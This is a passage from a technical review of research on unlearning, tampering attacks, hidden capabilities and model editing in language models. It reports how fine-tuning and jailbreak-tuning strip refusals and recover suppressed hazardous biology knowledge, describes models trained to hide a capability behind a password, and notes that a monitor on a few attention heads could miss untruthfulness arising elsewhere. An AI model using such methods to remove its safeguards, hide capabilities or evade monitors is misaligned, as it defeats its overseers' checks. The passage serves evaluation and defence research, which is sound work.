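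The researchers attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Four of these were automated searches for effective text, and the fifth was written by hand. The other six tampered with the model's activations or weights, and three of these were forms of fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions for the original model and four of the unlearning methods, using the version of each with the best unlearning score.

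| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce. It had the highest unlearning score, (44 − 1) ÷ 45 = 0.96, because accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by 44 points out of a possible 45, while general ability fell by about 1. Tampering brought back nearly all of the hazardous knowledge, but the best prompt attack raised accuracy by only 2 points, so an evaluator who used only prompts would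 probably have thought the knowledge was gone.

Tamper attack resistance, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, was the only method that held up. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's accuracy by more than 10 points. But the model's score on a test of written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and by the same formula its unlearning score was (42 − 38) ÷ 45 = 0.09. A model that can barely write fluently isn't much use to anyone, so its resistance doesn't show that a useful model could have the same protection.

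Tampering also recovered at least as much knowledge as prompting on 64 of the 65 models, comparing the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. To see whether this would hold for an unfamiliar attack, Che and colleagues used a private one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the co-authors affiliated with the Institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

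Other kinds of tampering were more useful for forecasting. When pruning, perturbing activations or fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered a lot of knowledge from a model, prompt attacks tended to do so too. Che and colleagues tried to predict how much the most successful prompt attack would recover from each model, using the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering. The variance explained rose from about 59% to 69%, which is helpful but far from decisive.

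All 65 models descend from one base model, and most are successive snapshots of the same few training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would. The forecasts also depended on the task, since most of the tampering results on WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted results on a different biology evaluation from the Institute. The researchers repeated the study on nine models, most trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

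In a talk about these experiments, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argues that developers should run fine-tuning tests even on models whose weights they keep private. He thinks a model's resistance to brief fine-tuning could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* contrasts fine-tuning tests with a more convenient method, in which developers prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model and reuse it to evaluate many capabilities. Prompting a compliant model avoids refusals, but it could still miss knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. Fine-tuning can also underestimate what other attacks can achieve. The Institute's attack beat it on 5 of 65 models, and a safety case would have to allow for such exceptions.

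In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then compared methods for bringing it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, while steering the activations was ineffective. An evaluator who had tried only steering might have wrongly concluded that the capability was missing.

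### TamperBench and the strength of the attack

Che and colleagues mostly studied suppressed knowledge in one model. Hossain and colleagues have since used *TamperBench* to test refusals in 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had extra defences. The tests covered nine tampering threats. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of which were not meant to do harm, and the ninth perturbed activations. A grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

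All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74 while keeping most of their general ability. Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of them. It combines fine-tuning with techniques from jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's refusals. Its average score was 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on harmful examples. Early tests suggest that size offers no protection. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that took the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

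A high score after tampering can have more than one cause. In the Qwen3 family, chat models mostly scored lower after tampering than the base models they were built from, but in the Llama 3 family they scored higher. Hossain and colleagues inspected the answers and found that the tampered Llama chat models refused about as often as the base models but seemed to give better answers. Their higher scores probably reflect greater competence, so anyone ranking models by this score would confuse a more capable model with a less protected one.

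The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. The results depended heavily on the attack. When they tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, it cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no defence in this comparison kept the score below 0.82. In a February 2026 abstract, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as the leading defence. They dropped that claim from the August conference version and reported that current defences largely fail.

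Tampering tests, like prompt tests, give only a lower bound on what a model can do. They avoid the endless search through prompts, but nobody can try every possible change to a model's weights. Even if every attack tried so far fails, a stronger one might still work.

### Did the tampering reveal the knowledge or teach it?

When a tampered model stops refusing and gives a competent answer, it usually had the competence already. Unlearning is harder to judge, because a model that answers biology questions correctly after training on biology papers may have learnt the answers from those papers. In that case, the attack doesn't show what knowledge the unlearning left behind.

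Some of Che and colleagues' results count against this. In one of their fine-tuning attacks, a single training step on non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on such text is unlikely to have taught a model so many specific facts. But the text and the questions covered the same subject, and the researchers did not check whether the text could help a model answer the questions.

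Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule out teaching. They began with a strict definition of removal, under which the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learnt that date instead, removing the fact should leave weights that do not differ in any predictable way from those of the model that learnt 1948.

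Nobody can measure this directly in a large network, so they estimated it by making the model unlearn a set of facts, retraining it on 628 of them and testing it on the other 157. They chose facts that don't help with guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. Knowing when a treaty was signed, for example, doesn't tell anyone when a volcano erupted. If the model recovers the year of the eruption after retraining on the year of the treaty, that information must still have been in its weights.

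They reported the result as

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the 157 test facts. Retraining the original model too allows for any benefit from practice with the question format. For knowledge from pretraining, which included historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous biology, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried. In a test with historical dates and one of the methods, accuracy still recovered when they made the unlearning strong enough to do serious damage to the model's other knowledge.

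Two controls make this result more convincing. In the first, the researchers invented names and birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on the test set rose no higher than 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so retraining on some of these facts does not teach the others. In the second, they built a model that they knew contained the facts in hidden form. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then did the unlearning in the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

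Deeb and Roger also found an exception with the birthdays. When they taught a model these invented facts by fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the usual way, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Since the original model can't score above 100%, the unlearned model's accuracy was also below 35%, which is hard to distinguish from the 31.2% of a model that never knew the facts. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, although they had only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model will overestimate how well it works.

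Failure to recover a fact would not prove that the model had lost it. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some of them would not help recover the rest. The design also can't be used for general skills, because it's hard to divide a skill such as writing computer code into independent pieces and retrain on half of them.

### Models that never learnt the material

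A researcher can be more confident that a model lacks knowledge if it had little chance to learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They also applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered data. This gave them models that had probably never learnt the material and a model that had learnt it and then had it suppressed.

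The circuit-broken and filtered models scored nearly the same on ordinary tests. Both did much worse than the unprotected model on hazardous biology and about as well on other subjects. The circuit-broken models did slightly worse than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, but slightly better when the models had to judge each answer separately.

Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology quickly brought back the hazardous knowledge in the circuit-broken models but did not change the filtered models' scores. This may be the clearest evidence that the circuit-broken models still contained the knowledge, because the training text did not include the answers. The filtered models also substantially resisted training on the hazardous subject itself, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that this resistance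 was more than ten times that of the methods developers apply after pretraining.

They are cautious about how much protection this gives. Someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands, and enough training on the right material should eventually teach any model dangerous information. Obtaining that material may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous information.

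How much knowledge tampering appears to recover also depends on how researchers measure it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They therefore discarded questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the options together. Perturbing a filtered model's activations raised its score on the multiple-choice questions but not on the added test, so they suspect that the attack taught it to guess better. Che and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice scores from WMDP-Bio. Tampering recovered 57% to 71% from every model except the one with tamper attack resistance. Choosing the longest answer would not alone explain these results, but better guessing might account for part of them.

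A model that lacks certain knowledge may still use it when the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a summary of the relevant biology paper in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it well. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence they tested, alone or combined with filtering, resisted fine-tuning together with a supplied text. Filtering also seems to remove facts more effectively than tendencies. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text without making their models reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to comply with a harmful request.

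### Measuring how much the model had to learn

Researchers rarely have an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data to compare with the one they are testing. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose instead measuring how much information the model absorbs during fine-tuning. If the model already had the capability, a little information should be enough to bring it out.

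They measure the cost of each answer in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 50% pays 1 bit, one that gives it 25% pays 2 bits, and one that is certain pays nothing. The excess description length is then

total cost of the training answers, each predicted before the model trains on it − number of training answers × average cost of a new answer after training

Two models might train on 100 yes-or-no questions, starting with guesses, which have a loss of 1 bit each, and ending certain of the right answer to any new question. If one model's loss is 1 bit on each of the first three questions and zero after that, it has absorbed 3 bits. If the other's loss falls evenly from 1 bit to zero, it has absorbed about 50. The two models have the same accuracy as each other before and after training, but the first probably had the capability already and the second probably had to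 learn it. If the answers were random, a model's loss would total about 100 bits during training and would still be 1 bit on each new question, so the model would have absorbed nothing that generalises.

*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to language models, reports that when training elicits an existing capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance. The measure isn't a perfect detector, because the result depends on the training algorithm and, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a model may absorb some bits early on just by learning the expected answer format. They state that it measures improved prediction, not how the network represents what it has learnt.

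### Where the capability is and how the model hides it

Even when quick recovery shows that unlearning had only weakly suppressed the knowledge, several different internal mechanisms could have produced that result.

Suppose a model stores the answer to a question as k and computes

output = g × k

where g is a single weight that applies to every question. Unlearning could change g from 1 to 0. Another model might compute

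output = k − (s × k)

and unlearning could change s from 0 to 1. Both models now output 0, and both output k again if retraining on a few questions restores the original weight. They would get identical results in Deeb and Roger's experiment. But in the first model the unlearning blocked the answer, while in the second the answer still gets through and another term cancels it. Only an examination of the internals could tell which had happened.

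Che and colleagues looked for hints about mechanisms in the pattern of successful attacks. They tabulated how much knowledge each attack recovered from each model, then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few combined scores from which most of a table can be reconstructed. Three such scores accounted for 89% of the variation. The researchers took this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, and Casper presents it as some evidence that the attacks use common circuitry.

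This is weak evidence about mechanisms. The 65 models included both early and late snapshots, and unlearning had suppressed much more in the late ones. Any effective attack would tend to recover more from the later snapshots, so the attacks' results would correlate even if the attacks worked in unrelated ways. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also report that prompt attacks correlate strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks correlate less well with each other and with prompt attacks. They infer that tampering works through different mechanisms from prompting. This conflicts with the first reading, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

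Tampering also reveals little about where a capability is. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight in the network, so its success doesn't point to any particular part. Even a very small change may not locate the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. The researchers chose those parameters at random, so there is no reason to think the capability was stored in them.

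## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is located?

Editing one layer or a few attention heads seems to show more about where a behaviour is located than full fine-tuning does, and interpretability researchers have often used such edits to confirm that they have found the right place.

### The missing premise

Wang and Veitch (2024), in a workshop paper and a longer blog post that share the title *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examine the reasoning behind these studies. As an argument, it runs:

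1. A method such as probing or patching picks out a location in the network.
2. An edit at that location changes the behaviour as predicted.
3. Therefore, the behaviour is located there.

The conclusion needs another premise, that edits at other locations would not work as well.

Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with either "Seattle" or "Paris", and its four layers add 0, 4, 1 and 0 to Seattle's lead. "Seattle" wins by 5, mostly because of layer 2. If a researcher edits layer 2 so that it adds 8 less, the lead becomes 5 − 8 = −3 and the model answers "Paris". The same change to layer 4, which had contributed nothing, also gives −3, so the successful edit to layer 2 doesn't confirm that layer 2 stores the fact.

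In a real network, later layers respond to what earlier layers have added, so the same edit may not work equally well at every location. Researchers have to test this by editing other locations too.

### Tracing a fact and then editing it

The best-known case concerns factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the clean and corrupted runs use the same prompt. They corrupted a run by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, such as "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. They then restored clean activations at one layer and one token at a time. They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements.

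The measure for each location is

tracing effect = probability of "Seattle" with the clean activation restored − probability with the noise alone

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention heads in later layers carry the result to the end of the prompt.

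They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory that turns a key vector for the subject into a value vector containing what the model knows about it. ROME first searches for a value, v, that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that the subject's key, k, produces that value:

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

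Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as required. The method sets u to minimise the change in other keys' values.

After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

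Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects were strongest. They concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they had averaged both results over many facts. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of those layers would not show which layer had stored the original fact.

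### Does tracing predict the best layer to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should help researchers choose which layer to edit for each fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. Edits usually changed layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing effects were strongest elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

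They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success with

rewrite score = (probability of new answer after edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

For example, an edit that raises the new answer's probability from 2% to 51% scores 0.49 ÷ 0.98 = 0.5. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

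The researchers then used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect or both.

| Task, editing method and score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact with ROME, rewrite score | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false fact with ROME, score on paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
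| Erase a fact with ROME, rewrite score | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Force the right answer on a noisy prompt by fine-tuning five layers, rewrite score | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to predict. Paraphrase scores are a better test because the choice of layer leaves most of their variation unexplained, and adding tracing explained only 2.4 percentage points more.

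The last row shows the task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing most closely. The model receives the same kind of noisy prompt, and the edit has to restore the right answer. Tracing helped most here, but added only about 3 points. The main result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it isn't simply due to every fact being spread across the whole network.

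Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override information that other layers added, as the edit to layer 4 did in the Space Needle example. On their reading, tracing shows where activations carry a fact, whereas editing shows where a change can override it. Tracing may therefore correctly show where a model recalls a fact, even though it is a poor guide to where to edit. It did help identify the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

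Their experiments covered short English prompts and two fairly small models, but later work mostly supports their findings. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), follow-up studies found the same weak relationship in other models and with other evaluations. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing is unstable even for a single fact. Tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording, though the results tended to fall in the same general region of the model.

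An exception comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where tracing effects had faded. Researchers therefore can't assume that tracing will find the best layers to edit in a new model, but some still use it to choose them, as in the fact-editing method *Moir* (2026).

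### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

Hase and colleagues showed that a standard localization method was a poor guide to editing. Wang and Veitch asked whether a successful edit is evidence of where a behaviour is located, using a case in which the evidence initially looked strong.

They repeated an earlier study that had made a model more truthful by steering a few of its attention heads. The model, Alpaca-7B, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe to tell from the head's activations whether the model had just read a truthful or a false answer, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

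To steer a head, they took its average activation on truthful answers, subtracted its average on false ones, and added a multiple of the difference while the model generated text. They scored the model's answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, since a model could avoid false statements by saying nothing useful. As a control, they steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. The selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

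Wang and Veitch saw a problem with using this control to supply the missing premise. The probe and the steering direction both came from the same activations. If a head's activations are similar for truthful and false answers, the probe will be inaccurate, and the steering direction, which is the difference between the average activations, will be mostly noise. Edits to the random heads may therefore have failed because the steering directions were poor, even if those heads were suitable places to edit.

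The researchers therefore searched for the best edit at each location. They used a form of preference training that raises the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones. Without restrictions on which heads it could use, the training made the model's answers almost ideally truthful and informative. They then confined the edit to chosen heads. In each layer, the edit adds

(a · o) × Wb

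to the residual stream, where o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads and W is the matrix through which those outputs enter the stream. Training sets a, which controls the strength of the edit on each input, and b, which controls its direction. To confine the edit, the researchers set b to zero for every head outside the chosen set.

With these optimized edits, changing only the 16 selected heads worked about as well as tuning all the heads. Changing 16 random heads often worked about as well too, including for the same random sets that had failed under simple steering.

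An edit to sixteen heads might still be flexible enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Optimized edits at five of them worked as well as tuning the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work. However, the single-head restriction applied to b but not to a, so an edit that wrote through one head could still adjust its strength using the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer.

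### Why optimizing the edit removes the evidence

The effect of an edit depends on both how much changing that location can do and how well the particular edit does it. Suppose the best possible edit at either of two heads would raise the truthfulness score by 10 points, but simple steering raises it by 9 points at the first head and 1 at the second. The steering results would suggest that the behaviour is located in the first head, even though the best edits would work equally well at both.

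Optimizing the edit also makes a negative result more informative. When a crude edit fails at a random location, a better one might still have worked there. A thorough search that finds no working edit makes it more likely that the behaviour can't be produced by editing that location.

A powerful enough optimiser can produce almost any behaviour by editing almost any part of a model, so its success at either random or selected heads is weak evidence of how the unmodified model works. Wang and Veitch's result doesn't prove that truthfulness has no location in the model. In the Space Needle example, layer 2 provided most of Seattle's lead, even though an edit to layer 4 worked just as well. Researchers would need other evidence to show layer 2's role, such as the effect of ablating each layer.

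The selected heads may also be special in a narrower way. Optimized edits at these heads did slightly better than edits at random heads on multiple-choice questions, which test how the model ranks fixed answers instead of what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might affect what the model "knows" more than what it says, but caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of location either. They tested one model and one rather broad behaviour, truthfulness, and a single fact might be easier to locate.

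### Side effects and durability

Two edits can succeed equally well on the original prompt, but one might change unrelated facts, fail when somebody rephrases the question, or disappear after a little retraining. Localization could therefore be useful even if it doesn't determine whether an edit works on that prompt.

A small comparison in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a successful edit does not show where a behaviour is located. The success rate of edits to Gemma3, a model that handles images as well as text, hardly depended on how the researchers chose the layers to edit. It was 94.8% for the last three layers, 95.2% for layers chosen by causal tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. On a stricter test of whether the edits generalised, the scores were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3% respectively.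 But on the corresponding test of whether other knowledge stayed the same, causal tracing scored 17.4%, below the 19.8% for the last three layers.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the method of localization matters. Causal tracing selects components by their effect on the output, so it may favour those that turn a fact into an answer over those that retrieve it. If an edit disables only the path to the answer, the model could still reach the fact by another route. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the components that first add the fact to the model's activations, which they call the fact-lookup mechanism.

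The researchers worked with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their datasets lists 1,567 athletes and their sports. Probes showed that the models' activations began to encode an athlete's sport in roughly layers 2 to 8, so the researchers treated the MLPs in those layers as the mechanism that looks up the sport. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs and compared the result with fine-tuning other parts of the model.

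In one task, the models were trained to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often they still answered correctly for those athletes, so lower figures mean better forgetting.

| Part of the model trained | Original prompt | Multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| Components chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
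| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Training the lookup MLPs worked best when the question changed format, and had little effect on the models' general ability or their knowledge of other athletes. It did much better than causal tracing, but training the whole model, which required no localization, came within 9 percentage points of it.

The random control is weaker than it appears. Models edited at random components still answered the original prompt correctly 95.2% of the time, so they had forgotten very little. Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for tracing, lookup and whole-model training, but reused the tracing settings for the random components. By Wang and Veitch's standard, they therefore did not test the best edit at the random locations.

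To test durability, Guo and colleagues changed the sports that the models associated with selected athletes, then applied Deeb and Roger's retraining test. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original information after edits placed by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. But in the appendix, they describe the random and whole-model baselines as "competitive" on this test. On a second dataset of more varied facts, no edit lost more than 7% to retraining, so that test could hardly distinguish between locations.

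They also used probes to look for the true sport in the edited models' activations. After edits placed by causal tracing, probes in the early layers could still identify it almost perfectly. Probes identified it least often after edits to the lookup MLPs. This supports the idea that the lookup edits removed the information earlier in the model, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers had chosen the lookup layers with the same kind of probe.

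Together, these results show that causal tracing was a bad way to choose where to edit, and that the lookup MLPs were a good choice, especially when the question changed format. They don't rule out other good choices.

### When researchers know where the knowledge is

In most models, nobody knows where a fact is stored, so researchers can only check one localization method against another. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting knowledge in weights they had chosen beforehand. They trained two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. The task was to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three.

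They scored each unlearning method by how well its changes picked out the weights that held the details to be forgotten:

localization precision = probability that a random weight inside the target set shows a stronger sign of editing than a random weight outside it

A method that ignores location scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The researchers measured the sign of editing in several ways and used each method's highest score. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, while an "oracle" method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO made the model forget almost as well as the oracle did. This is direct evidence against inferring location from success, because an edit can remove a behaviour without concentrating on the weights known to hold it.

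Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the information by retraining the edited models on other people's details, then prompting the models 200 times about each of 100 people whose details were supposed to have been removed. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO's leaked somewhat more, and models edited with the two methods designed to locate knowledge before removing it leaked many.

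But precision wasn't always necessary for durability. On phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted retraining as well as the oracle. In the larger model, one of the imprecise methods leaked no phone numbers. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so the difference on email addresses may not come from location alone. Applying the oracle's objective to an equally large random set of weights would separate the two explanations.

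Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such well-defined places. Training may also change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on locations found before further training, but reports that gradient-based methods could predict some of the components that would matter afterwards.

Side effects are also hard to interpret as evidence of location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and three unlearning algorithms the same. Models whose representations of different knowledge overlapped less could forget more while retaining more of their other knowledge. An edit may therefore do less damage at one location because the knowledge there overlaps less with other knowledge, rather than because the location is the main store of the target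 fact.

### A fair test of location

A fair test should give edits at other locations the same chance to succeed. Researchers should edit several random sets of components, each the same size as the chosen set, using the same data and training objective and tuning each edit separately. They should compare edits that succeed equally on the original prompt, because a stronger edit may last longer only because it does more damage. They can then test each edit on rephrased questions, related facts, general ability and resistance to retraining.

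| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The edit works at the chosen location, and nobody has tried others | The behaviour can be changed from there |
| Optimized edits elsewhere do equally well on every test | Nothing special about the chosen location |
| Edits elsewhere succeed but cause more side effects or are easier to reverse | The chosen location is a better place to edit |
| Optimized edits elsewhere fail | Control over the behaviour depends on the chosen location |

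How much evidence researchers need depends on how they plan to use the result. Someone who wants to correct a single fact may need only a precise, lasting edit. But Wang and Veitch argue that if a developer wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching 16 attention heads, those heads must be unique or at least necessary for truthfulness. Otherwise, a change elsewhere in the model could make it untruthful without the monitor detecting it.

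## Does a steered model compute in the way it normally does?

A steered model can give the same answer as an unsteered one but reach it by a different computation. Steering may write a new value that later layers use as they would any other, or it may push the output towards a particular answer regardless of what those layers would normally have done.

An edit to a network's activations can change a value the network goes on to use, or it can only push the output towards a particular answer. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the next instruction. Suppose a network keeps a running total, currently 6, and the next instruction is to add 3. It should answer 9, but after an edit it answers 12, which either kind of edit could cause. If the edit changed the stored total from 6 to 9, the network should answer 10 when told to add 1, and 18 when told to double the total. If the edit only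 pushed the output towards 12, the network would still favour 12.

### Writing a value that the next step uses

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran this kind of test on language models, using a task whose rules they knew completely. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. Each of the eight possible states has a visible part, which depends only on which moves the model has read, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order.

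One version of the task follows the multiplication rules of the quaternions, a number system that includes 1, i, j, k and their negatives. The visible part is 1, i, j or k, and the hidden bit is the sign. Because i × j = k but j × i = −k, the same moves in a different order can give the opposite sign. The other version follows the rotations and reflections of a square.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight model, to write out these states. They then edited the layer 12 activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, without changing the written text. The edit added the average difference between activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 of the 3,584 dimensions. They tested cases in which the original and edited states would lead to different next bits. The model continued from the edited state in 80% of cases for the quaternions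 and 91% for the square. With control edits, in random directions or outside the chosen 16 dimensions, it did so in about 2% of cases and nearly always continued from the original state instead.

A further test kept the edited state but swapped the next move, to check that the edit had not simply supplied an answer. Suppose the edit changes the state from 1 to −1. The model should then write −i if the next move is to multiply by i, and i if it is to multiply by −i. An edit that only pushed the model towards a minus sign would produce −i both times. The model chose the bit that fitted the actual move more often than the one that fitted the other move, by 57 percentage points for the quaternions and 68 for the square.

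Another control used an activation copied from a run in which the model was actually in the edited state, but the next bit was the opposite of what the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, so the copied activation supplied a state to compute from without carrying over the old answer.

The same edit had no such effect on models that had seen the same moves but were trained only on final answers or not trained on the task at all. In every model, a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token, because the bit was written there, but only the models trained to write out each state used it in this way. The result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%.

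In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the point of the edit. When Qwen wrote those states itself, it continued from the edited state in 90% of cases for the square but only 66% for the quaternions, below the success threshold of 70% the researchers had set in advance. They also had to discard runs in which Qwen had already made a mistake, which left 77% of runs for the square and 46% for the quaternions.

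Shih and colleagues also looked for how later layers read the value. For the quaternions, ablating a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. For the square, ablating any single connection removed at most 24%, and ablating a set of four removed 69%. A value can therefore occupy only one or two dimensions even when the computation that reads it is spread across several connections.

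### Function vectors

Most steering methods are not designed to write a value with a known role. One of the best-known methods uses function vectors. Todd and colleagues introduced them to make a model perform a task without showing it examples.

To build a function vector for translation, researchers give the model ten English words with their Spanish translations, then an eleventh word to translate. They also make a version that no longer demonstrates the task by shuffling the translations, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". They average each attention head's output over the correct prompts, insert that average into runs on shuffled prompts, and select the heads for which this most raises the probability of the right translation. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs. Adding a multiple of it to the residual stream at the last token can make the model translate.

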